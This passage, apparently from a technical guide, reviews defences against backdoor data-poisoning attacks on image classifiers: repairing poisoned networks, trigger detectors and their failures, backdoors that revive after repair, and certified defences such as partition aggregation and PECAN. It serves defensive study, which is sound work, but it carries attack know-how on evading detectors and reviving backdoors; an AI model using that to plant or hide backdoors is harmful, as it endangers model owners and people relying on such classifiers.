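Even after the most effective repair, the attack still worked 70% of the time. Random patches were about as hard to remove as coded ones, so this resistance doesn't seem to come from cross-class transfer. It may have more to do with the size of the dataset or the strict limit on lost accuracy. When Schneider and colleagues let fine-tuning reduce accuracy further, it removed more of the backdoor.

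Two of the four tests were weaker than they could have been. For fine-pruning, the researchers cut the pruning rate to 0.1% of the last convolutional layer to stay within the accuracy limit. That layer has 512 filters in a ResNet-18, so 0.1% of it, taken literally, is less than one filter. For Neural Cleanse, they describe removing the backdoor with the candidate trigger that the outlier test picks out. They don't report repairing every class at once, the approach that worked on traffic signs.

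Fine-tuning on more clean data removed the universal backdoor completely within the same accuracy limit, but it took about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images, even for the model with 2,000 poisoned samples, which was the easiest of the three to repair. Checking that many images at one minute each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. An owner with that many clean images could also train a new network on them alone. It would inherit nothing from the old network, but it would probably be less accurate than one trained on the full dataset.

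Lin and colleagues tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation against IU under the same limits. The methods lowered its attack success by 3.6 to 7.8 points. Unlike the coded patch, IU did not become much harder to weaken as the poison increased. At eight samples per class, the methods still lowered its success by 3.6 to 7.0 points, but the attackworked at least 84% of the time.

### Detectors for other kinds of attack

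Neural Cleanse also performs poorly against all-to-X attacks. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for attacks that use a single trigger with any mapping from source classes to target classes. The detector reconstructs a trigger for each pair of source and target classes. Suppose a yellow square makes the model classify stop signs as "give way" and give-way signs as "speed limit". The trigger reconstructed for the first pair should then also work on the second, because the same square causes both errors.

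For every two pairs, UMD measures this as the share of images from the second pair's source class that the first pair's trigger sends to the second pair's target. It picks a group of pairs whose triggers work on each other but not on the rest, then checks whether the triggers in that group are unusually small. The next table shows results for attacks that assigned each class a different target at random.

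| Dataset | Attacks found by Neural Cleanse | Attacks found by UMD | Clean models flagged by Neural Cleanse | Clean models flagged by UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| German traffic signs | 35% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 15% | 100% | 10% | 20% |

The false-alarm rates are rough, since CIFAR-10 had only ten clean models, but they are above UMD's 5% target. After detection, Xiang, Xiong and Li used the reconstructed triggers to repair CIFAR-10 models, and average attack success fell to 11.2% or less in every setting.

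UMD can also detect a few separate triggers if it searches for several groups of pairs in turn. In ten CIFAR-10 models with three triggers each, it found 28 of the 30 triggers and raised two false alarms. But it still compares each group with pairs outside the groups, on the assumption that those pairs are clean, and a universal backdoor that works on every class leaves no clean pairs.

Computing time also grows quickly with the number of classes. A model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered class pairs. Reconstructing a trigger for every pair would take about 169 days at 14.6 seconds per trigger, the speed of Neural Cleanse on a small face network. The largest dataset in the UMD tests had 43 classes.

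*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tests for backdoors without reconstructing triggers. For each class, it starts from random noise and searches for the input that the network assigns to that class by the widest margin over any other. This margin tends to be unusually large for a class with a backdoor.

A simplified linear network shows why. Suppose it assigns every training image its given label by a margin of at least τ. A clean stop sign then scores at least τ higher for "stop" than for "speed limit". With the trigger added, the same sign must score at least τ higher for "speed limit". The trigger must therefore change the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ, while an ordinary image is only guaranteed a margin of τ.

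MM-BD needs no clean images. It works for many types of trigger and any number of source classes, but its basic version assumes a single target class. The detector fits a distribution to all the class margins except the largest, then tests whether the largest is an outlier. If every class is a target, the other margins are inflated too, so the largest may not stand out. Neural Cleanse has the same problem.

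### Detector scores below guessing

Lin and colleagues ran MM-BD and four other detectors on IU. MM-BD flags a model when its p-value, the chance of seeing such an extreme margin in a clean model, is below 0.05. The three backdoored models had p-values of 0.075, 0.120 and 0.129, so MM-BD flagged none of them. Because IU targets all 1,000 classes, this result is weak evidence about how well its triggers are hidden.

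The second detector, BARBIE (2025), counts the ways a model differs from known clean models. The count rose from two to three to four as the poison increased, just short of the limit of five. Lin and colleagues set that limit using only a few clean models.

The other three detectors check individual images. SCALE-UP changes the image and IBD-PSC changes the network, and both look for predictions that stay the same. STRIP overlays each image with others and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. The next table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one.

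| Detector | 2 poisoned samples per class | 5 per class | 8 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A detector that scores well below 0.5, the score for guessing, can still be useful if the defender reverses its ranking. Lin and colleagues instead treat low scores as evidence of stealth and call the attack undetectable where IBD-PSC scored 0.27. That score means the clean image looked more suspicious than the triggered one 73% of the time, so the reversed ranking would score 0.73, nearly as good as the 0.75 that IBD-PSC reached with more poison. STRIP's 0.31 would become 0.69. STRIP may score so low because the image it overlays masks the faint noise, so predictions for triggered images change more easily than predictions for clean ones.

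The results therefore show that these detectors fail when used in the normal way, but not that triggered images are indistinguishable from clean ones. Using the difference in a working filter would still be difficult, because IBD-PSC's ranking changes direction between two and five samples per class and a defender doesn't know which case applies. A score of 0.73 is also modest. If the detector's outputs for clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images would catch only about a third of triggered ones.

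### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired models with five recent methods, then trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images, of which at most a few dozen were poisoned. In models repaired with two of the best methods, the attack's average success rate rose back to about 82% and 85%, while the same training had little effect on a model that had never had a backdoor.

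If someone keeps updating a repaired model with new data from the same source, a few leftover poisoned images could undo the repair. An attacker may also be able to reactivate the backdoor without further training. Min and colleagues also generated faint patterns that did this when added to triggered images, raising attack success by 66 points on average. Patterns made for one repair method worked less well on models repaired with another, with an average success rate of 32.1%.

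The repair lasted when the researchers trained on real triggered images with their correct labels. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, attack success averaged 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the retraining that revived the other backdoors. Most owners don't have the real trigger, so Min and colleagues developed a method that uses reconstructed triggers. It computes each training step from a mixture of the repaired and backdoored weights, where the backdoor is still partly active. This pushes the network further from its backdoored state.

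After retraining, average attack success with this method was 3.7% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. (The paper's text gives less than 4.5% for all datasets, which doesn't match its tables.) On Tiny ImageNet, the repair lowered clean accuracy by almost five points, more than twice the limit in the universal-backdoor tests. All of these attacks had one target class, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a universal backdoor.

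A defender who knows the trigger can also block an attack without changing the model's weights. In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare a network's features for triggered and clean images and find the 18 main directions in which they differ. They then remove most of each new image's features along those directions. On CIFAR-10, with two to eight triggers for one target class, this reduced average attack success from over 94% to 2.07%.

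The main version of this filter requires sample images that contain the attacker's triggers. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a "near-oracle" assumption. The filter might also damage a network with a universal backdoor, because the triggers may work through the same features as ordinary images. Even in the CIFAR-10 tests, removing 100 directions instead of 18 cut clean accuracy to 57%.

### When to repair and when to retrain

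Repair is worth trying when the owner can't retrain and mainly fears an attack on one or a few classes. It is most promising if screening has found some poisoned images, because the owner can correct their labels and train the network to ignore the trigger. With a universal backdoor, correcting poison from some classes might also weaken the triggers for others, since the triggers share parts, but no one has published a test of this. An owner without poisoned images could reconstruct a trigger for every class and train against all of them, even if no class stands out.

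If a universal backdoor is plausible and the training data still exists, retraining is safer than repair. The owner has to screen the whole dataset first, or the new network will learn the same backdoor. Training also has to start from scratch, because the backdoor could survive in the old weights. Until the new model is ready, the owner can use a repaired version of the old one for low-priority decisions and have a person confirm any prediction of a critical class.

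## Certifying predictions against poisoned samples

A certificate, unlike screening and repair, holds for any kind of poison, up to a stated number of poisoned samples. The limit applies to the whole dataset, so it doesn't matter which classes contain the poison. But certification lowers accuracy, and the loss is severe on datasets with many classes.

### One vote for each part of the data

The simplest method for neural networks comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

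1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each training image into a number, for example the sum of its pixel values. The remainder after dividing by *k* decides which of *k* parts the image belongs to.
2. The owner trains a separate model on each part.
3. All *k* models vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

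The part an image goes into depends only on the image itself, so adding or deleting one image never moves another to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so the owner has to sort the images and fix the random seeds. Adding or deleting one image then affects only one part and the model trained on it, so it changes at most one vote.

The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose class *c* wins with *n*(*c*) votes, and another class *d* gets *n*(*d*). After *r* insertions or deletions, *c* has lost at most *r* votes and *d* has gained at most *r*. Class *c* still wins if

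*n*(*c*) − *r* ≥ *n*(*d*) + *r* + *t*

where *t* is 1 if *d* comes before *c* in the list, and 0 otherwise. Solving for *r* gives

*r* ≤ [*n*(*c*) − *n*(*d*) − *t*] ÷ 2

The certificate is the smallest of these limits over all other classes, rounded down.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph of a stop sign. "Stop" gets 140 votes, "parking" 60, "give way" 30, "speed limit" 15 and "no entry" 5. If "stop" comes first in the list, the certificate is (140 − 60) ÷ 2 = 40. In the worst case, 40 poisoned samples turn 40 "stop" votes into "parking" votes, and "stop" wins the 100–100 tie. One more poisoned sample could make it 101 to 99 for "parking". If "parking" came first in the list, it would win the tie, so the certificate would be 39.

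This proof doesn't depend on the samples' labels. Forty poisoned samples affect at most 40 models, whether they are all labeled "parking" or labeled with 40 different low-priority classes. Cross-class transfer can make a poisoned sample more powerful inside a model, but the proof assumes that a single sample gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. It also assumes that every sample lands in the part where it does the most damage, so an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the hash.

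### What 2,000 poisoned images would cost

Even if all *k* models vote for the same class, the certificate can cover at most *k*/2 changes. Replacing an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new image may land in a different part. Certifying a prediction against 2,000 replacements means covering 4,000 changes, which requires a gap of at least 8,000 votes, or 8,001 if the runner-up wins ties.

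The next table applies this to a dataset the size of ImageNet-1K, using two attacks from the earlier plan. It assumes that all the models agree and that the winner also wins ties.

| Attack | Changes | Fewest models | Images per model | Images of each class per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 images added | 128 | 256 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 128 images replaced | 256 | 512 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 images added | 2,000 | 4,000 | 320 | 0.3 |
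| 2,000 images replaced | 4,000 | 8,000 | 160 | 0.16 |

The last two rows are unachievable with any amount of computing power. An ImageNet-1K class has about 1,280 images, so at most about 1,280 parts contain one, and a model trained from scratch can't learn a class missing from its part. The correct class can therefore win by at most about 1,280 votes, however many models the owner trains. That limits the certificate to about 640 changes, or 320 replaced images.

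The next table shows how quickly accuracy falls on smaller datasets. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Median certificate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% |
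| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | None | 44.5% |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that a model trained on a few dozen examples can cast a useful vote. On the other two datasets, adding models lowered the median certificate because the models were weaker and disagreed more. The last row has no median certificate because fewer than half of the predictions were correct.

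In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested the method on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Models | Largest possible certificate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 35.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 32.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 26.0% |
| 9 | 4 | 23.6% |
| 16 | 8 | 18.3% |

Using 16 models reduced accuracy by almost two thirds, in return for a certificate that covered at most eight changes to the training set, or four replaced images. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks as the number of models grew, and training all 16 took only 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model.

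An owner can estimate the loss of accuracy with little compute by training one model on a *k*th of the data. In these tests, the vote of all *k* models was only three to eight percentage points more accurate than one such model.

Better voting rules are unlikely to remove this drawback. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate, based on how many examples a task needs. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. The most promising improvement would then be to use models that need less data. For example, the owner could start every model from features learned on a separate, trusted dataset. The certificate would still hold, but it wouldn't cover poison in that dataset.

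The hash could also use an image's web address instead of its pixels, so that a swapped image would stay in the same part and count as one change. Hashing only the domain name would put all the images from one website in the same part, so an attacker who bought an expired domain could change only one vote. The certificate would then be measured in domains, which may be a more natural unit for data from the web. These guarantees follow from the proof, but Levine and Feizi's experiments split the data by image.

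### Larger certificates from the same data

Partition aggregation assumes that every poisoned sample turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) presents finite aggregation, which makes this worst case less likely. The owner splits the data into *k* × *d* parts and trains *k* × *d* models, copying each part into the training sets of *d* models. Each model still trains on 1/*k* of the data.

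A poisoned sample now reaches *d* models, which may not all have voted for the winner. For example, it might reach four models, of which two voted "stop", one voted "parking" and one voted "give way". If the attacker switches all four to "parking", the gap between "stop" and "parking" shrinks by two votes for each "stop" model, one for the "give way" model and none for the "parking" model. The total is five votes, compared with eight under partition aggregation's assumption of two per model. At a given attack size, this method raised the share of test images that were correct and certified by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on German traffic signs. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the owner has to train *d* times as many models.

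*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the vote instead. A first round picks the two leading classes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. In the stop-sign example, 50 models voted for neither "stop" nor "parking". If 35 of them prefer "stop" and 15 prefer "parking", the second round ends 175 to 75, and an attacker would need more than 50 changes to reverse it.

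The final certificate may be lower than 50, because the attacker could instead keep "stop" from reaching the run-off, or replace "parking" in the run-off with a class that has a better chance against "stop". The method calculates which option needs the fewest poisoned samples. Combined with finite aggregation, it raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on German traffic signs. In some cases, a run-off with ordinary partitions did better than finite aggregation with about a thirty-second of the training compute. Clean accuracy can fall slightly.

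Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data, so the samples can overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also gives certificates. They certified that 91.1% of MNIST test images would be classified correctly even after 100 changes to the training set, counting a replaced example as one change.

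Wang, Levine and Feizi report that partition aggregation certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned samples and about 34% against 20, while methods based on random samples, such as bagging, certified less than 40% and 25%. Certificates from random samples also have a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in that comparison. The chance of at least one error grows as the owner certifies more predictions.

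These gains of a few points help on small datasets but are far too small to make up for the accuracy lost on ImageNet.

### Certificates against wrong labels only

Certificates become much larger if the owner can trust the images and doubts only the labels, for instance when staff took the photographs and an outside company labelled them. In this case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn features from all the images without labels, and each model uses the labels in its own part of the training set only for the final step. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, half of the test images were classified correctly and certified against 392 changed labels, and clean accuracy was 89.0%.

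This version also treats each model as a black box and assumes that a single wrong label can control its predictions, though a real model usually tolerates several. LabelCert (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) calculates exactly how many wrong labels a very wide neural network can tolerate, but it is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to datasets the size of CIFAR-10. Its method, ScaLabelCert, uses regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting individual examples too closely. The regularisation is so strong that every training image has equal weight. With two classes, the prediction then depends on a sum. Each training image adds its similarity to the new image if its label matches the prediction, and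 subtracts it otherwise.

Suppose five training images contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2 to a prediction, a total of 10. Changing a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker does best by starting with the largest. Changing the first label lowers the total to 2, and changing the second lowers it to −4, which reverses the prediction. The prediction is therefore certified against one changed label but not two.

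A second method, EnsembleCert, combines such results for a group of models. For each model, it takes the number of labels that must be changed to switch the model's vote to each class. It then finds the set of vote switches that changes the group's outcome and requires the fewest changed labels.

| Dataset | Models | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 changed labels |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 |
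| MNIST | 12 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 |

Ten models treated as black boxes can never certify a prediction against more than five changed labels, so using their internals brings a large gain. But the 26.5% improvement over the existing approach claimed in the abstract is the difference between 219 and 173 changed labels, and both figures come from the same kind of very wide network. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 simpler models had already reached a median of 392 on CIFAR-10, under a stricter definition that also counts wrong predictions. The new method's main advantage is that it needs 10 models rather than 1,000.

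Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Some of its predictions were provably safe against up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi could certify none against more than 500. In several tests, a single model had higher certified accuracy than a group of models trained on separate parts of the data, so splitting the data may not always be the best way to certify predictions.

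The results are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though the error for real networks shrinks as they get wider. The results also depend on strong regularisation, which can reduce accuracy. Most importantly for backdoors, they don't cover altered images. The stickered stop signs in *BadNets* and the universal backdoor both change images as well as labels, so neither LabelCert nor EnsembleCert gives a guarantee against them.

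### What a certificate means for a triggered image

Partition aggregation certifies the prediction only for the exact image that the models receive. If someone puts a yellow square on a stop sign, the models vote on the altered sign and that vote has its own certificate, so a certificate of 40 for the clean sign does not cover the altered one.

For the stickered sign, a certificate of 40 means that if the training data contains at most 40 changes, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer to the same stickered sign. That answer could still be wrong, because a large sticker might hide the word "stop" and confuse even models trained on clean data. Wang and Feizi therefore limit their claim about backdoors to triggers that fail without poisoned data. Some of the triggers in *IU* and *FFCBA* may not meet this condition, because their design already pushes clean networks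 towards the target class.

A large vote gap also doesn't show that a prediction is safe if the attacker poisoned more samples than the defender planned for. Suppose the attacker gets one effective poisoned sample into each of 250 parts. All 250 models may then classify the stickered stop sign as "speed limit", which gives the largest possible certificate, 125. The proof still holds, but it covers only 125 changes, and the attacker made 250.

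When the number of poisoned samples exceeds the certified number, splitting the training data may still help, depending on the trigger. Wang and Feizi tested this on the small ImageNet pictures with two triggers, a black patch covering a sixteenth of the image and a single black pixel. All the poisoned samples had the same target class.

| Trigger | Poisoned samples | Success, one model | Success, 16 models |
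|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Patch | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Patch | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Single pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| Single pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Wang and Feizi explain that an attack often needs a minimum number of poisoned samples in one model's training data, whatever the poison rate. Splitting 1,281 samples among 16 models leaves about 80 for each, which is too few to teach a model the single-pixel trigger but more than enough for the patch. Sixteen models would offer little protection against 128 samples with a visible patch.

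If the 2,000 poisoned samples of a universal backdoor were split evenly among 16 models, each model would get 125, or one sample for every eight classes. Whether the models could still learn the shared parts of the triggers from so few samples is an open question.

### Certifying the data and the image together

A stronger guarantee would cover both the poisoned samples and the trigger. An early attempt used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes the most common answer. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that this could work in theory, but that existing smoothing methods had limited effect.

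Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed the idea further. The owner makes many copies of the training set, adds different noise to each, trains a model on every copy and combines the results. The certificate limits the combined size of the triggers in the training data:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < *R*

Here ‖δᵢ‖ measures how much the trigger changes poisoned image *i*, and *R* is the certified limit. If all *r* poisoned images contain a trigger of size *s*, the condition becomes √*r* × *s* < *R*. Quadrupling the number of poisoned images therefore halves the trigger size that the certificate covers. With 2,000 poisoned images, each trigger must be smaller than about *R*/45.

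RAB's guarantee only compares the prediction for a triggered image with the prediction from a model trained without triggers. According to the paper's formula, that model's training set still contains the attacker's wrong labels. The guarantee also holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi note that the largest certificate in the RAB paper's test on two handwritten digits was 2 pixels for the entire set of 13,007 training images.

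Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, combined partition aggregation with a separate test of each model. For every new image, the test tries to prove that no trigger up to a chosen size could change the model's answer. A model abstains if the proof fails. The certificate is

(certified votes for the winner − certified votes for the runner-up − abstentions − *t*) ÷ 2

rounded down, with *t* for ties as before. Abstentions count against the winner because a trigger might turn all of them into votes for the runner-up. If 120 of 250 models have certified votes for "stop", 40 have certified votes for "parking" and 30 abstain, the certificate is 25 when "stop" wins ties.

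PECAN guarantees that, as long as the poison and the trigger stay within their limits, a triggered image gets the same prediction that models trained on clean data would give the clean image. The prediction can still be wrong, but only if those models would also misclassify the clean image.

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and malware detection. It reduced the average success rate of *BadNets* attacks from 90.2% to 0.7%, and that of a backdoor attack on malware detectors from 66.4% to 2.2%. *BagFlip*, an earlier method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, also covers both kinds of change, but it took hours to compute a certificate that PECAN computes in seconds.

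PECAN has the same accuracy problem as partition aggregation, and a larger trigger also makes more of its models abstain. The universal backdoor's patch covers 3.8% of an image, or about 1,900 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A limit on the number of changed pixels also can't cover blended triggers, which alter nearly every pixel. Nothing in the published results suggests that PECAN could certify a useful share of predictions against a universal backdoor on ImageNet-1K.

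Some recent research has extended certificates to other kinds of data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for example, certifies models that classify networks of linked items, such as users of a social network, against arbitrary changes to the items and links.

### One attack on many predictions

The certificates described so far assume that an attacker can choose a different set of poisoned samples for each test image, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the largest number of predictions that one set could change.

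Suppose three models vote on three photographs of stop signs.

| Photograph | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | Stop | Parking |
| B | Stop | Parking | Stop |
| C | Parking | Stop | Stop |

"Stop" wins each vote by two to one, so none of the three predictions is certified against even one inserted sample. But a sample that takes over model 1 can change only the predictions for A and B, and a sample that takes over either of the other models can also change only two predictions, so at least one photograph stays correctly classified after any single insertion.

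Computing the exact guarantee for a large test set would take too long, so Chen, Li and colleagues divide the images into small groups and add up the worst-case result for each group. This gives a lower but valid guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) includes a similar collective certificate for partition aggregation and applies it to models that generate text.

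A collective certificate suits an owner who cares about overall accuracy, such as a company that sorts holiday photographs. An owner whose classifier reads stop signs needs individual certificates, because one misread sign could kill someone and an attacker may target only one image.

### Reporting certificates for critical classes

Like a mean attack success rate, certified accuracy averaged over all classes can hide the critical ones. An owner should therefore report it separately for each critical class *y* and each planned number of changes *r*:

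certified accuracy(*y*, *r*) = (test images of *y* that are correct and have a certificate of at least *r*) ÷ (all test images of *y*)

For stop signs, this measures how well the model resists an attack that makes it misread them, but not the risk that it will read other signs as "stop". To assess that risk, the owner can calculate a certificate against each wrong answer, using only the gap between the winner and that class. The next table lists these certificates for the stop sign with 250 votes.

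| Wrong answer | Votes | Gap to "stop" | Changes that provably can't produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Give way | 30 | 110 | 55 |
| Speed limit | 15 | 125 | 62 |
| No entry | 5 | 135 | 67 |

If wrongly predicting "speed limit" is the only dangerous mistake, the owner can report 62 instead of 40. To protect a critical target class, they would report the share of test images from all other classes for which *r* changes provably can't make the classifier predict that class.

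The same approach works for collective certificates. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate the worst case over only the images that the model classifies correctly, and an owner can restrict that set further to one critical class. The result is

(correct images of *y* − most of them that *r* changes can alter at once) ÷ (all test images of *y*)

The report should also state whether *r* counts insertions, replacements or changed labels, since a certificate for 40 insertions covers only 20 replaced images. It should give the largest trigger that the certificate covers, or state that it covers none. Otherwise, a reader could assume that a certificate for clean test images also protects against a backdoor.

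Small test sets make certified accuracy for individual classes uncertain. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images provide 50 per class. If the predictions for 45 of them are correct and certified, the class's certified accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. An owner with ten critical classes can reduce that margin by collecting several hundred trusted test images for each.

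## Testing whether the protection works

Certificates reduce accuracy too much on a dataset the size of ImageNet-1K, so most owners have to test a defence by experiment. They can poison a copy of their own training set, run the defence on it, and measure how often the attack still succeeds. Published results are a poor substitute because a defence can perform very differently on another dataset. When Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences with default settings, only Meta-Sift worked on ImageNet-1K, with attack success of at most 0.7% and clean accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy with Meta-Sift was 12.6% even when the data contained no poison.

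### A test on the owner's own data

The test needs a separate copy of the data, and machines that can't release a model to users. The owner keeps a list of every poisoned file and deletes the models afterwards. A black-and-white grid in one corner of the image is a harmless trigger because it works only on models trained on the test data. Testing for cross-class transfer requires triggers that share parts across classes, as in the universal backdoor.

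Like the original transfer experiment, the test keeps the poison in the critical classes fixed and varies it elsewhere. For a dataset with 1,000 classes, ten of them critical, the owner could use these five set-ups:

| Set-up | Poisoned samples in each critical class | Poisoned samples in all other classes | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0 | 0 | Shared parts, at test time only |
| Own poison only | 1 | 0 | Shared parts |
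| Transfer | 1 | 4,500 | Shared parts |
| No critical poison | 0 | 4,500 | Shared parts |
| Random triggers | 1 | 4,500 | Random |

For each set-up, the owner trains a model without the defence and measures the attack success rate for every critical class. They then apply the defence and measure again. The contribution of the other classes is

transfer = success with poison elsewhere − success with own poison only

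Suppose the two rates are 70% and 2% before the defence, and 30% and 1% after it. The defence has cut transfer from 68 percentage points to 29, but poison in low-priority classes still accounts for most of the remaining 30%.

The set-up with no poison in the critical classes tests whether poison elsewhere in the dataset can still affect them, which published studies leave open. If the attack's success rate in every critical class stays as low as the clean model's, checking those classes thoroughly may be enough against this kind of trigger. If the rate is high, the owner has to protect the whole dataset.

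The attack also has to work before the defence is applied, or the test can't show whether the defence stopped it. Abad and colleagues found that many papers don't report how well the attack works without a defence. Identical codes may have made the universal backdoor fail on some classes, so the owner should give every critical class a distinct trigger.

Screens should also be compared with random deletion, because a screen that discards 40% of the data would remove about 40% of the poison even if it picked images at random. Retraining after deleting the same number of random images gives a baseline for measuring how much the screen's selection contributes.

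### Repeated runs and the worst class

Sampling error is small in a test like this. Almost all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images can carry the trigger for a given class, so the margin of error is under half a percentage point. Differences between training runs matter more. Abad and colleagues repeated a *BadNets* attack ten times on CIFAR-100 at a 0.5% poison rate. Clean accuracy was stable under most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely under more than half of the defences.

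If a defence fails in one training run out of five, it would still pass three repeats with different random seeds 51% of the time (0.8³), and ten repeats 11% of the time. One clear failure is enough to reject a defence, so an owner with little computing power can start with three repeats of the transfer set-up and run more only if the defence passes them all.

The test report should give the highest attack success rate for any critical class in any run, along with the mean, because averaging can hide a high rate in a single class or run.

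### Triggers that fool a clean model

Some triggers work even on models trained without poison, because the attacker optimised them to push images towards the target class. Huang and colleagues measured this by testing the same kind of trigger on a clean PreResNet18 (a variant of ResNet-18) and on one trained with 1% poison. They made the triggers with four different networks.

| Network used to make the triggers | Success on the clean model | Success on the poisoned model |
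|---|---|---|
| PreResNet18 | 75.5% | 96.5% |
| ResNet18 | 61.4% | 96.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8% | 84.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9% | 81.6% |

In the first row, poisoning raised attack success by only 21 points. Even a perfect screen, which removed every poisoned sample and no clean ones, would leave attack success at about 75.5%. By contrast, in a test with one target class, an ordinary *BadNets* patch succeeded 0.5% of the time on a clean model and 99.9% on a poisoned one.

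The clean-model control can also prevent an owner from rejecting a good defence. After FLARE had screened CIFAR-10, an untargeted attack that blends a pattern into the image still succeeded 63.6% of the time. But Hou and colleagues found that the trigger succeeded 69.6% of the time on a model trained without poison, so the pattern probably makes many images hard to recognise, whatever the training data contained.

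Neither of the two main universal-backdoor studies reports how a clean model responds to the triggers, although Schneider and colleagues do give a clean model's accuracy on ordinary images. In their transfer experiment, success on the observed classes was negligible when the other classes held little poison, which indirectly suggests that the coded patches don't work by themselves.

The omission matters more for *IU*, because Lin and colleagues trained their trigger generator to fool a clean ResNet-18. Two of their results suggest that the triggers don't fool every clean network. At the lowest poison rate, the triggers rarely worked on a vision transformer trained on the poisoned data, and they would probably work no better on a clean one. When Lin and colleagues tried another type of generator, its triggers succeeded only 0.08% of the time on a new model trained on data that was 0.62% poisoned.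 The researchers explain that success during the generator's training did not carry over to models trained on the poisoned data.

But neither result shows how often the final *IU* triggers would fool a newly trained, clean ResNet-18, so it is still unclear how much of the attack's success comes from poisoning.

### Why a detector can be mostly wrong

A detector can flag too many images even when its error rates look acceptable. Schneider and colleagues tested STRIP, the detector that overlays images, on the universal backdoor. When they set it to flag 10% of clean images, it missed 39% of the images with a patch trigger and 68% of those with a blended one.

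Suppose an owner uses STRIP at that setting to screen 1.28 million training images, of which 2,000 contain the patch.

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 2,000 | 1,220 |
| Clean | 1,278,000 | 127,800 |

The precision, or share of flagged images that are poisoned, is

1,220 ÷ (1,220 + 127,800) ≈ 0.9%

For the blended trigger, STRIP would catch 640 poisoned images, and 0.5% of the images it flagged would be poisoned. Deleting everything it flagged in the patch example would remove a tenth of the clean data and leave 780 poisoned images. Checking the flagged images by hand, at one minute each, would take about 2,150 hours.

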